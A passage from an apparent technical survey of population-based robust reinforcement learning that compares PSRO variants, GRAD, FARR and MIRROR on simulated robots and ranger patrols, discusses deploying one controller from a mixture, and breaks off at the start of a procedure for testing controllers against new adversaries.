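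Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on four card and dice games, giving each method the same number of simulated steps. The largest game was Goofspiel with 13 cards, where players secretly choose cards to bid for prizes. The table gives the estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs. AlphaRank is a solver that weights policies by how often they would survive in a simulated evolutionary process.

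| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium weights | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSD-PSRO, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| NeuPL, AlphaRank weights | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

NeuPL had lower population exploitability at first, but Global PSRO finished with about a third of NeuPL's. After 38.4 million steps, Global PSRO had already reached 0.160, lower than any value PSRO with equilibrium weights reached in the comparison. The diversity reward lowered PSRO's final exploitability from 0.230 to 0.149 with equal weights but raised it slightly, from 0.193 to 0.211, with equilibrium weights.

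Further tests suggest that the selection step produces much of the gain. When the program picked one of the candidates at random, or trained only the candidate from the ordinary solver, most of the advantage disappeared. Sharing a network can't explain the result alone, because NeuPL also shares one. In Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, ordinary PSRO did as well or slightly better, presumably because its restricted game soon resembled the full one.

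The measure favours Global PSRO somewhat, since the method is designed to minimise it. It also assumes that someone can find the best mixture of the final population, and Zhang and colleagues did not count the simulation needed to find that mixture for the evaluation. They report ordinary exploitability separately.

All of these variants still require training a new network for every addition or teaching one network to play many roles. Kubíček and colleagues' single network needed fewer samples than PSRO, which suggests that a growing population is not always the most efficient way to represent a mixture. That comparison and the tests of Global PSRO both used games in which a player's moves are bids, bets or card choices. Best responses for a walking robot take much more computation to train and are less reliable, which could favour a method that needs fewer additions or uses less computation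 to check each candidate.

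## Best-response populations in robust control

Training best responses on a robot takes a lot of resources, but researchers have applied PSRO to simulated robots and to planning wildlife patrols. The three most detailed studies each change the game as well as the training method. GRAD limits how fast a disturbance can change, FARR penalises the adversary for choosing impossible conditions, and MIRROR scores controllers by regret instead of return. An improvement over earlier methods could therefore come from the new game, the population, or both.

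### GRAD: disturbances that change gradually

Most adversaries for robots face a limit on the size of each disturbance but can reverse its direction at every step. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, point out that real wind rarely behaves this way, and they add a limit on the change from one step to the next. If $p_t$ is the disturbance added to the controller's observation or action at step $t$, the adversary must satisfy

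$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$, the limit on how much the adversary's action can change per step, to $\epsilon/5$. An adversary pushing at full strength $\epsilon$ in one direction then needs ten steps to reach full strength in the opposite direction. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, the limit has no effect.

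The size limit alone allows every gradual disturbance, so adding a limit on how fast the disturbance can change could never help a perfect adversary, but it sometimes helps a learned one. Liang and colleagues attacked controllers trained with WocaR-PPO, an earlier method that estimates the worst case without training an adversary. The attack worked well when the limit on change was $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$ and did less damage as they loosened it. Since a looser limit only adds options, the adversary's training must have failed to find the more damaging attacks. Liang and colleagues suggest that the tighter limit makes the search easier. A controller can therefore look robust against ordinary attacks because the adversary's training didn't find the gradual ones.

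GRAD ("game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense") is PSRO with both limits on the adversary. In each round, it uses PPO to train one new controller and then one new adversary. Over the first half of training, $\epsilon$ and $\bar\epsilon$ grow from zero to their final values, so disturbances are weak early in training.

Both players use recurrent networks, whose memory lets a single GRAD adversary keep pushing in one direction without a population. The limit on how fast the disturbance can change makes a steady push easier. The controller, unlike those in the RAP experiments, can also infer the wind's direction. These features weaken one argument for a population, that a single adversary can't represent a steady wind from an unknown direction.

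Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if the game has finitely many actions and every learned response is close to a best response. The proof doesn't cover their experiments, because the robots' motor commands are continuous.

### What GRAD was compared with

Liang and colleagues ran their experiments on the simulated hopper, walker, half-cheetah, ant and humanoid. They trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished controller and measured the controller's average return over 100 episodes. They ran ten random seeds per method and reported the run with the median robustness.

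The adversary attacked the controller's observations, its actions, or both. The main baseline for observation attacks is PA-ATLA-PPO, which trains one controller and one adversary in alternation. Its adversary picks a direction in which to shift the controller's action, then computes a false observation that produces the shift. Mixed-ATLA does the same for attacks on observations and actions together. The baselines for action attacks include PR-MDP and NR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues' replacement and blended games.

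| Attack on | Baselines trained on gradual disturbances | GRAD's reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A retrained version of PA-ATLA-PPO | 45% on average over the strongest baseline, under gradual attacks |
| Actions | None reported | On the humanoid, 17% under standard attacks and 40% under gradual ones |
| Both | Mixed-ATLA | Over 20% on the humanoid under standard attacks; at least 10%, and 30% on several robots, under gradual ones |

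The 40% lead is the hardest to interpret. GRAD was trained on gradual action disturbances, and nothing in the paper indicates that the baselines were, so part of the lead may come from familiarity with the test. Such familiarity can't explain the 17% lead under standard attacks, which GRAD wasn't specifically trained on. But GRAD may also have been trained for longer, and the paper doesn't give training lengths for the action baselines.

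The observation results are a better comparison, because the retrained PA-ATLA-PPO faced a single adversary with the same two limits, but it still had less training than GRAD. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah and 20 million on the ant and humanoid. The ATLA baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the difficulty of the task. If both split the tasks the same way, GRAD had five times as much training on the easier robots and twice as much on the harder ones. Training both methods for the same number of steps would show how much of GRAD's lead comes from the population. Also testing a population with equal weights would show whether solving the restricted game helps.

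GRAD's training-step totals are small for a population method. Ten million steps is a seventh of what a single RAP run used, so GRAD must have trained either few policies or each one only briefly. Training took about 20 hours on one V100 GPU for the three easier robots and about 40 hours for the ant and humanoid.

Liang and colleagues also tried an attack that applies the limit on change to the mean of the past ten disturbances. On the humanoid, GRAD scored 2,736 and the better baseline scored 2,017. On the half-cheetah, the scores were 4,439 and 4,228, a difference smaller than either method's standard deviation. This test did not include the retrained baseline.

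Changes to the robots' physics gave mixed results. On a hopper with a stiffer leg joint, GRAD earned a return of 2,692, compared with 2,359 for the better version of robust natural actor-critic, a method designed for errors in the simulator. On the walker, the two methods differed by only 2%. Training on gradual disturbances gave little protection when Liang and colleagues restricted the half-cheetah's back actuator. GRAD's return fell 77%, from 6,047 to 1,369, though the best baseline earned only 1,143.

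### FARR: penalising impossible conditions

The designer of a GRAD adversary still has to choose the disturbance limit $\epsilon$. If it allows disturbances that no controller can withstand, the adversary will choose them because they lower the return most. The controller then learns nothing useful about the disturbances it could withstand.

For some systems, a designer can calculate whether the disturbances are too strong for any controller. Suppose that at each step a motor can push a cart by up to 1 and a gust can push it by up to 2. The gust can always move the cart outward by at least 1, so no controller can keep it within any fixed boundary. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives general conditions of this kind from a system's eigenvalues and from the sizes and shapes of the allowed states, inputs and disturbances. There is no such formula for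 a warehouse simulator with thousands of possible layouts.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, a 2022 workshop paper by JB Lanier and colleagues, lets the adversary choose impossible conditions but makes them unprofitable. The method, FARR, calls a condition $\omega$ feasible if some controller can earn an expected return of at least $\lambda$ in it. It then replaces the ordinary payoff with

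$$h_\lambda(\theta,\omega) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \max_{\theta'} h(\theta',\omega) < \lambda \\ h(\theta,\omega) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This payoff goes to the controller, so a large $C$ is a large loss for the adversary. If $C$ exceeds every possible return, the adversary does better with any feasible condition than with any infeasible one, whatever the controller does. An equilibrium of the new game is therefore also an equilibrium of the original game with the infeasible conditions removed. The designer only has to choose $\lambda$ and doesn't need a list of the feasible conditions.

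Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must decide whether to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The robot doesn't know which cabinet holds the bowl, and it is penalized for a failed attempt. Lanier and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and $C = 500$. The other payoffs in this table are illustrative.

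| Robot's choice | Left | Middle | Right (locked) | Right, with FARR's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the bowl | 3 | 1 | −2 | 500 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

In the original game, the adversary can put the bowl in the locked cabinet, and the robot's only equilibrium strategy is to do nothing. But in practice the bowl is always in an unlocked cabinet, so doing nothing is the wrong strategy to learn. With the penalty, the adversary chooses the middle cabinet and the robot always tries to fetch the bowl. This equilibrium is pure, so the improvement comes entirely from the change in payoffs.

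The result depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the locked cabinet would count as feasible because doing nothing earns 0 there, so the robot would go back to doing nothing. At $\lambda = 2$, FARR would exclude the middle cabinet even though the robot can open it. Lanier and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda$ to the lowest return that an ideal controller would earn in any condition expected after deployment.

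Setting FARR's threshold to $\lambda$ does not guarantee a return of $\lambda$. A condition counts as feasible if the best controller for that condition alone earns at least $\lambda$, but the deployed controller has to handle every feasible condition without knowing which one it faces. In the wind game, both winds are feasible at $\lambda = 8$ because leaning the right way earns 10, but no controller can guarantee more than 6 without knowing the wind.

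### Training and testing FARR

In each round, FARR trains one new controller against the adversary's current mixture and adds three randomly chosen conditions. For each condition, it also trains a separate controller, the evaluator, to estimate the highest possible return. If the estimate is below $\lambda$, every controller's payoff in that condition becomes $C$. An evaluator that learns badly can make a difficult but feasible condition look infeasible. These errors will tend to remove the hardest feasible conditions, which a robust controller most needs to practise on.

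Training the evaluators also takes a lot of computation. On the half-cheetah, each training run takes 7 million steps, so one controller and three evaluators take 28 million per round. Drawing conditions at random is workable with two parameters, but Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that more parameters would require a better search.

The first test, Lava World, is a five-by-five grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal anywhere except the starting cell. The controller loses 1 point per step until it finds the goal and 15 points if it enters the lava, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, and $\lambda$ is −10, so every goal in the lava is infeasible.

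An ordinary zero-sum adversary always puts the goal in the lava, so the controller jumps in immediately. Searching for 20 steps would lose it more than 15 points. Domain randomization produces the same behaviour because most cells contain lava. FARR's controller searches the platform and has the best worst-case return over the feasible goals.

Lava World also provides direct evidence of cycling in a very simple robust-control game. When the controller, adversary and evaluator trained together continuously, their policies cycled and were nearly deterministic for most of training. The worst-case return under FARR's objective never rose above −9. The equilibrium needs an adversary that spreads its goals over many cells, and PSRO, which mixes policies, did converge. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods used different learning algorithms.

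The other tests use the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. At every step, the simulator draws a horizontal force between −100 and 100 from a beta distribution whose two parameters the adversary controls. With both parameters at 1, every force in the range is equally likely and the average is zero. With parameters of 10 and 1, the average force is about 82 in one direction. The parameters stay fixed for the episode, so a mixture of parameter settings can produce a mostly steady wind from an unknown side.

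To find the feasible conditions for testing, Lanier and colleagues trained seven controllers on each of 121 parameter pairs, or 847 per robot. They then ran each method's final controllers in every feasible condition and recorded the lowest average return. Because only two parameters vary, this grid comes much closer to an exhaustive search than training a few neural-network adversaries does.

They repeated the test with three values of the threshold $\lambda$ per robot. The ordinary adversary consistently chose conditions so difficult that the controller failed to learn. FARR's adversary mixed moderate conditions with barely feasible ones, and its controllers were robust across the feasible set for each $\lambda$. Domain randomization sometimes also did well, as on the hopper at the highest threshold, presumably because a high threshold leaves only milder conditions.

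These robot experiments show the value of FARR's payoff but not of a growing population, because Lanier and colleagues used PSRO for every method except domain randomization so that they could compare objectives. Only the Lava World experiment compares PSRO with training a single adversary. ROLAH also guards against over-caution, by averaging over the worst few adversaries, but it does not check whether a condition is possible.

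So and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, study the related task of keeping a system safe when some starting conditions make safety impossible. Their method estimates the feasible set while it trains the controller. In two simulators, its controllers covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than those of the best earlier method. It also avoids training an evaluator to convergence for every condition, because one safe run proves that safety is possible. This shortcut requires a deterministic simulator, as So and colleagues acknowledge, because a safe run under random disturbances could be luck.

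### MIRROR: regret instead of return

Another way to stop the adversary from concentrating on hopeless conditions is to compare the controller with the best that anyone could have done. The regret of controller $\theta$ in condition $\omega$ is

$$\text{regret}(\theta,\omega) = \max_{\theta'} h(\theta',\omega) - h(\theta,\omega)$$

In the zero-sum version, the adversary tries to maximise regret and the controller tries to minimise it. A condition in which every controller does equally badly causes no regret, so the adversary has no reason to choose it.

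The cabinet game shows how regret shifts the adversary's weights. Doing nothing causes a regret of 3 if the bowl is on the left, 1 if it is in the middle and 0 if it is behind the locked door. Fetching causes no regret on the left or in the middle, but a regret of 2 at the locked door. If the robot fetches with probability $x$, its expected regret is $3(1-x)$ on the left and $2x$ at the locked door. Both equal 1.2 at $x = 0.6$. The adversary keeps the robot's expected regret at 1.2 by choosing the left cabinet 40% of the time and the locked one 60% of the time.

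| Objective | Where the adversary puts the bowl | How often the robot fetches | Return: left, middle, locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | Locked | Never | 0, 0, 0 |
| FARR, $\lambda = 1$ | Middle | Always | 3, 1, −2 |
| Worst-case regret | Left 40%, locked 60% | 60% | 1.8, 0.6, −1.2 |

A regret adversary never chooses the middle cabinet, the hardest feasible one, because a wrong decision there causes little regret. It chooses the locked cabinet most of the time, because a failed attempt there causes less regret than leaving the bowl in the left cabinet, so the adversary has to choose the locked one more often to keep the robot from always fetching. Using regret therefore reduces over-caution but does not exclude impossible conditions. Lanier and colleagues saw something similar in Lava World, where a regret adversary chose mostly feasible goals but also some in the lava, and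 the controller's worst-case performance was worse than FARR's.

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, applied this objective to rangers who patrol against poachers. The controller divides a limited patrol budget among squares of one kilometre by one kilometre, for example once a month, and its return is the amount of wildlife at the end. The probability that a poacher sets a snare in square $i$ is

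$$\text{logistic}\Big(z_i + \beta\,a_i^{(t-1)} + \eta \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} a_j^{(t-1)}\Big)$$

where $a_i^{(t-1)}$ is the previous patrol effort in the square and $z_i$ is its attractiveness to poachers. A negative $\beta$ means that patrols deter poachers, and a positive $\eta$ means that they drive some of them into neighbouring squares. Xu and colleagues found both effects in seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The rangers don't know the exact values of $z_i$, so the adversary, called "nature", chooses them from a given range.

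MIRROR grows a population of patrol policies and a population of attractiveness values. Training a new patrol policy is no harder than usual. The best possible return for each set of attractiveness values doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. The adversary's task is harder because it has to find damaging attractiveness values and also the best patrol policy for them. MIRROR uses one network for both and alternates between updating the policy, the attractiveness values, and the two together.

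Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one condition sometimes did worse there than a policy trained for another. MIRROR therefore also trains policies for slightly altered conditions and compares all stored policies in each stored condition to estimate the best return. Once trained, extra policies add little computation because solving the table is quick. The convergence theorem assumes exact best responses, and the experiments stop after at most ten rounds, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results.

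In simulated parks of 25 to 100 squares, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting that Xu and colleagues tried. They varied plan length, park size, deterrence strength, the starting distribution of wildlife, the patrol budget and the uncertainty about poachers. Longer plans increased MIRROR's regret only slightly but the baselines' regret considerably. One baseline trained against a single regret-maximising adversary, so the objective alone can't explain MIRROR's better results.

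However, the regret measurement favours MIRROR. It uses the table of stored conditions and policies, which includes the baseline policies. A mixture that solves the table can't have a higher maximum regret than any single policy in it. If the final mixture solved the same table used for scoring, MIRROR could not have lost, and only the size of its lead would be informative. The table can also understate every method's regret, since it may lack the worst condition or the best policy for it. A fairer test would draw new conditions and train new policies to measure the regret in them.

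Deterrence in the simulator is also much stronger than the park estimates. The default $\beta$ is −5, while the estimates range from −0.04 to −0.31. The estimates use rescaled patrol effort, so they may not be directly comparable to the default. Xu and colleagues did not test the patrols in a real park.

### Later applications and hardware

*VolleyBots* (2025) tests more directly how much training PSRO needs on robots with continuous motors. It compares PSRO with fictitious self-play in one-on-one drone volleyball, giving each method one billion simulated steps. Fictitious self-play completed more iterations and converged faster, because PSRO trained every new policy from scratch. PSRO with equilibrium weights also tended to favour its most recent policy, while fictitious self-play produced a more balanced population. The results might differ in a disturbance game, since volleyball is played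 between similar players, but a walking robot would also have to relearn basic skills for each new policy.

*UC-PSRO* (2026) ran into a similar limit in a simulation of drone swarms attacking air defences. It trains a version of PSRO whose policies take the commander's priorities as an input. Training lasted only eight rounds of 80 updates, and the new policies were still improving when it stopped. The paper warns that its exploitability results could change with more training, and it describes every speed, range and kill probability as a placeholder.

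Researchers have used the double oracle method in other security problems. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) applies it to attacks that feed false data to route-planning systems. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) applies it to ranger patrols and represents poachers with a diffusion model, a type of generative network. Like MIRROR, it caps the number of rounds to save time.

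Work on power systems and driving often uses an adversary without building a population of them. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) trained grid controllers with and without an opponent. With the opponent, training rewards were lower and varied less between runs. The paper presents the lower variation as a sign of robustness, but consistent training rewards don't show how a controller would handle a different attack. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) combines a game-theoretic model of the attacker with a learned defender on two standard test grids. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), an adversary generates dangerous traffic for a driving controller, also in a simulator.

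PSRO for robust control appears not to have been tested on hardware. GRAD and FARR ran only on simulated robots. Other methods have put learned opponents on real drones. In *MADR* (2025), two small Crazyflie quadrotors played a pursuit game, and the better pursuer kept the evader captured for an average of 26.4% of a three-minute flight, compared with 11.6% for the standard version. *AgilePE* (2026) trains a pursuer and an evader by self-play and includes a system for transferring them to physical drones. Neither paper tests whether a population of best responses makes a controller more robust on a real machine.

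## Choosing which controller to deploy

PSRO ends with a set of controllers and a probability for each, but a robot can run only one policy at a time. In the original wind game this causes no difficulty, because the controller's equilibrium strategy is always to brace. The choice becomes harder when no single posture is a good enough compromise. Suppose that bracing earns 4 instead of 6:

| Controller's posture | Wind from the north | Wind from the south | Average over both winds |
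|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Brace | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In equilibrium, the robot now leans north or south with equal probability, the wind blows from either side with equal probability, and the value of the game is 5.

### Why a best response can be fragile

Either lean is a best response to the even mixture of winds. But a robot that always leans north gets 0 in a steady south wind, so its exploitability is 5. A controller trained only against the final adversary mixture may therefore not be robust, even if the mixture is exactly right and training finds an exact best response. The last controller PSRO adds has the same weakness, since it is only a best response to an earlier mixture.

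Bracing is the most robust single posture, with an exploitability of 1, but no mixture of winds makes it a best response. If the wind blows from the north with probability $q$, the better of the two leans earns

$$\max\{10q,\ 10(1-q)\} \ \ge\ 5$$

and bracing earns only 4. The double oracle method therefore never finds it. Starting from "lean north" against a north wind, the method adds the south wind, then "lean south", and then stops with a gap of zero. Its mixture is an equilibrium strategy, but each posture in it can earn 0.

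*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* introduces FARR with the claim that a best response to the most difficult adversary mixture maximises worst-case performance. The claim is true of the original wind game with an even wind, but false here. The error does not affect FARR, because it returns the whole mixture of controllers.

### The adversary's mixture as a least-favourable prior

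A prior is a probability distribution over unknown conditions, chosen before seeing any data. Statisticians call the adversary's equilibrium mixture a least-favourable prior because it is the prior under which the best response earns least. It isn't a forecast, so an even prior over winds doesn't mean that half of all real winds blow from the north.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, study worst-case priors for environments whose dynamics the controller doesn't know. They point out that a controller that is a best response to the worst-case prior does not necessarily have the best worst-case performance. The worst-case prior and the zero-sum game that defines it already appear in Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*.

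A graph of return against $q$ shows why. Each posture is a straight line, and the best achievable return is the highest line at each point:

$$U^*(q) = \max\{10q,\ 10(1-q),\ 4\}$$

This curve is a V with its lowest point at $q = 0.5$, where the lines for the two leans cross. Each of those lines falls to 0 at one end of the graph. Only an equal mixture of the two has a flat line, with an average of 5 in every wind. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe such a crossing as the general case when there are finitely many policies. The original wind game is an exception because the bottom of its curve is the flat line for bracing.

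If a least-favourable prior has only one best response, that policy is safe to deploy, because the controller's equilibrium strategy must also be a best response to the prior and so must be that policy. *Quantum Minimax Theorem* (2014) proves a result of this kind for decisions based on quantum measurements. An engineer can rarely check uniqueness for a neural network, but several training runs that earn the same return with very different behaviour suggest that there is more than one best response.

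Kleine Buening and colleagues also compared the candidates in experiments on small environments with five states, two actions and episodes of 1,000 steps. They trained one policy jointly with the prior, one as a best response to a uniform prior, and one as a best response to the worst prior they had found. Across six test priors, the jointly trained policy was the most robust overall. This supports the warning about best responses, although the solutions were approximate and the environments were far simpler than a robot control problem.

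### What the existing methods return

The four methods differ in what they hand to the engineer and in what their experiments score.

| Method | Result of training | What the experiments score |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | One controller | That controller, against adversaries from other runs and under changed physics |
| MixedNE-LD | The last controller | That controller, with its exploration noise off, mainly under changed physics |
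| GRAD | A mixture of controllers | Average return against newly trained adversaries |
| FARR | A mixture of controllers | The mixture's average return in the worst feasible condition |

RAP has no good outcome in the changed wind game. When one adversary blows from each side, the controller learns to lean one way. Both adversaries then learn to blow against that lean, and training starts to cycle.

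FARR's evaluation in Lava World draws a new controller at the start of each episode. It averages the score over many episodes for each feasible condition and reports the lowest average. The coin toss between the two leans would score 5 and bracing would score 4, even though the coin toss makes the robot fall half the time. The score therefore doesn't apply to a robot that loads one member of the mixture and keeps it. Liang and colleagues don't specify whether they tested GRAD's mixture or a single policy from it, so an engineer can't tell which produced the published returns.

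### Drawing a controller for each episode

Drawing from the mixture before each episode preserves the full value of the game, but only if the disturbance can't depend on the draw. For a controller mixture $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\Big[\min_{\omega} h(\theta,\omega)\Big] \ \le\ \min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[h(\theta,\omega)\big]$$

On the right side, the adversary knows the probabilities but not which controller was drawn, while on the left it knows which controller is running. In the changed wind game, the right side is 5 and the left side is 0.

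Ordinary weather doesn't depend on which policy a robot draws from its mixture, but an attacker who watches the robot's first few steps might recognise the policy, especially if the robot keeps it for many episodes. An adversary that observes the robot in training can learn to do this too, and the measured return then already includes the resulting loss. If the adversary's training is too short, the mixture will look safer than it is.

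Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) analyse random decisions more generally in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*. They assume the source of randomness is independent of every uncertain factor in the problem. If the probabilities of the winds are known and only the average return matters, randomizing has no advantage, because the average return from a mix of postures can't exceed that of the best one. The paper gives broader conditions under which a deterministic decision is optimal, for example when the risk measure and the set of possible decisions are both convex.

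The result changes when the probabilities are unknown and the decision-maker wants protection against the worst of them. For any risk measure that reflects this aversion and meets a mild continuity condition, Delage and colleagues construct a problem in which a random decision beats every deterministic one. The changed wind game is such a problem if the engineer judges the robot by its average return in the worse wind. But the theorem proves only that such problems exist, so randomising may not help a particular robot.

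The protection also applies only to the average. If 1,000 delivery robots in the same steady wind each toss a coin to choose which way to lean, about 500 fall, and the average return is 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If all of them brace, none fall and the average is 4. An operator who cares only about total deliveries would therefore choose the coin tosses or assign exactly 500 robots to each lean. The fixed assignment removes the variation, as long as nothing can target the robots individually. A single toss for the whole fleet would have the same expected return, but either every robot would fall or none would.

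When a robot carries a patient down a flight of stairs, the outcome of that one run matters, not the average value of 5. The coin toss gives the robot an even chance of falling, while bracing keeps it upright in either wind.

If falls matter more than the payoffs reflect, the engineer should change the payoffs. Suppose a fall scores $-x$ instead of 0. The coin toss then averages $(10-x)/2$, which is less than the 4 from bracing once $x$ exceeds 2. Bracing becomes the controller's equilibrium strategy and also the best response to an even wind, so ordinary training against the mixture can find it.

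### Turning the mixture into one network

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to copy the actions of existing networks, the teachers. This saves storage, but a simple version can lose the behaviour that made the mixture useful. If half the teachers lean north from an upright position and half lean south, a student that minimises squared error will output the average and stay upright. A student could instead learn to choose each lean with probability 0.5, but without memory it might change direction at every step.

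The student must stick to its choice for the whole episode. It can do so if it receives a random seed that stays fixed, or if it remembers its own actions. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that any mixture of deterministic policies with memory has an equivalent single policy that has memory and randomises its actions. The standard construction starts with the mixture's probabilities $p_i$ and updates them as the episode goes on. After history $h_t$, the single policy follows teacher $i$ with probability

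$$w_i(h_t) \ \propto\ p_i \prod_{s<t} \pi_i(a_s \mid h_s)$$

where $\pi_i(a_s \mid h_s)$ is the probability that teacher $i$ would have taken the action $a_s$. At the first step, both leans have a weight of 0.5. Once the robot has leaned north, the teacher that leans south has a weight of zero, so the robot keeps leaning north.

A student that copied the mixture perfectly would have the same average return and fall just as often. In practice, copying errors can lead the student into states that no teacher visited, so it needs its own test against newly trained adversaries.

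Averaging the controllers' weights takes even less computation, because it requires no training, but it can destroy even behaviour that the controllers share. For example, a network that turns an input $s$ into the action $w_2\tanh(w_1 s)$ outputs $\tanh(s)$ when both weights are 1, and also when both are −1, because the signs cancel. Averaging these two networks makes both weights zero, so the resulting network always outputs zero. If the controllers behave differently, averaging may also produce a compromise that performs poorly. In the earlier example, walking upright is the compromise between the two leans, and it earned only 1 in a steady wind.

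Averaging controllers is more plausible when they are copies saved close together in one training run, like the samples that MixedNE-LD averages, than when they are trained separately, as in PSRO.

### Choosing one member of the population

An engineer who needs a single fixed policy can score each controller by its return against the adversary that does it most damage:

$$\max_i\ \min_{\omega}\ h(\theta_i,\omega)$$

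The selected policy needs no random draw, and an attacker gains nothing by learning which policy is running. In the changed wind game, if the population includes bracing, this rule selects it, and the average return is 1 unit lower than the mixture's. PSRO's population contains only the two leans, so the rule would have to select a policy with a worst case of 0.

The engineer therefore needs candidates from other sources, such as training runs with a higher penalty for falls. The payoff table isn't enough to compare them either, because it only includes adversaries found during training.

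### Controllers that identify the disturbance

A controller with memory may not need to compromise. In a steady wind, one robot braces for five steps to work out the wind's direction, then leans into it for the other 95. It earned 9.8 in the original game. With the lower payoff for bracing, it still earns 9.7, almost twice the coin toss's average, and it never falls.

The training mixture affects how quickly such a controller infers the wind direction. Suppose each sensor reading indicates the correct side 80% of the time, so each reading multiplies the odds of the side it indicates by 4. Starting from even odds, three south readings make a south wind 64 times as likely as a north wind. If 95% of the training winds came from the north, the odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of north, and two south readings still leave north slightly more likely. A controller trained on the even, least-favourable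 mixture has no such bias.

Kleine Buening and colleagues state that for any fixed distribution over environments, some deterministic policy with memory is optimal. Randomising may still improve the worst case when the robot can't observe what it needs to know. Suppose the robot must search eight cells for a hidden goal, checking one cell per step. If it always uses the same order, the adversary puts the goal in the last cell and the search takes eight steps. A random order takes 4.5 steps on average wherever the goal is. Memory keeps the robot from checking a cell twice, but the robot still can't observe the goal until it reaches it.

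A robot that has identified a steady wind can still have its return cut to 0.2 if the wind then reverses. Training only on steady winds would not expose this weakness, so the adversaries must include some that change the wind's direction. GRAD's limit on how fast a disturbance can change would give the robot time to detect the reversal. FARR's controllers for simulated robots use recurrent networks, as GRAD's do, but neither paper measures how much the networks' memory contributes.

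Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, train teams of agents to identify an adversary directly. One agent may be faulty or controlled by an attacker, and the others do not know which one it is or what its objective is. The adversary's type stays fixed for the episode, and the other agents update their beliefs about it from what they observe.

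To obtain a variety of adversaries, Kazari and Dán rate each attack by how much it harms a reference team that trained without adversaries:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

Here $V$ is the reference team's expected return under the attack, $V_{\max}$ its return without one, and $V_{\min}$ its return under the worst possible attack. The method divides severity into $K$ equal bands and trains one adversary in each band to do as much damage as it can to the current team. The team trains against mild faults as well as severe attacks, whereas RAP trains every adversary to do the most damage possible.

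They also prove that two adversaries with very different severities must behave differently, which should make them easier to tell apart. The guaranteed difference is modest. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. If the reference team's returns against two adversaries differ by 20, the bound implies that watching the adversaries' actions for 100 steps would typically shift the odds between them by a factor of about 7.

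Kazari and Dán report that their method, BATPAL, outperformed existing robust methods on several benchmarks and under many kinds of attack, including attacks not used in training. This is encouraging evidence for adaptive controllers, but they tested BATPAL on teams with a compromised member, not on a single robot under physical disturbances.

Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than it first appears. A policy trained for band $k$ has a regret of at most

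$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

against any attack in that band. With five bands, the regret in the mildest is at most a fifth of the full range. But the reference team already meets this bound without any adversarial training, because a mild attack is by definition one that costs it little. The bound also applies to a policy trained for one known band, while the deployed team has to work out which band it is facing.

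## Testing whether the trained controller can still be exploited

A controller can finish training with a high return just because its adversary was weak. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on the simulated robots in their benchmark, *RRLS*, using RARL and NR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues' blended action-noise game. When each controller was tested against its own adversary, the NR-MDP controllers earned more than the RARL controllers on four of the five robots, with 10,990 versus −74 on the half-cheetah. But when the researchers changed the robots' masses and friction, the NR-MDP controllers had lower worst-case returns than the RARL controllers on all five robots. The NR-MDP controllers also did worse than controllers trained without an adversary.

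Zouitine and colleagues warn that the first result does not show which method is better, because the methods' adversaries can do different things. The NR-MDP adversary may have learned badly, or action noise may be a mild disturbance for these robots. Training new action-noise adversaries against the finished controllers would help distinguish these explanations.

### A test procedure

Researchers often call a newly trained adversary an attacker and the policy it trains against the victim. A thorough test has five steps:

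1. Freeze the controller in the form in which the robot will run it. If the robot draws a policy from a mixture before every episode, the test should do the same. If each robot keeps one policy, test every policy separately.
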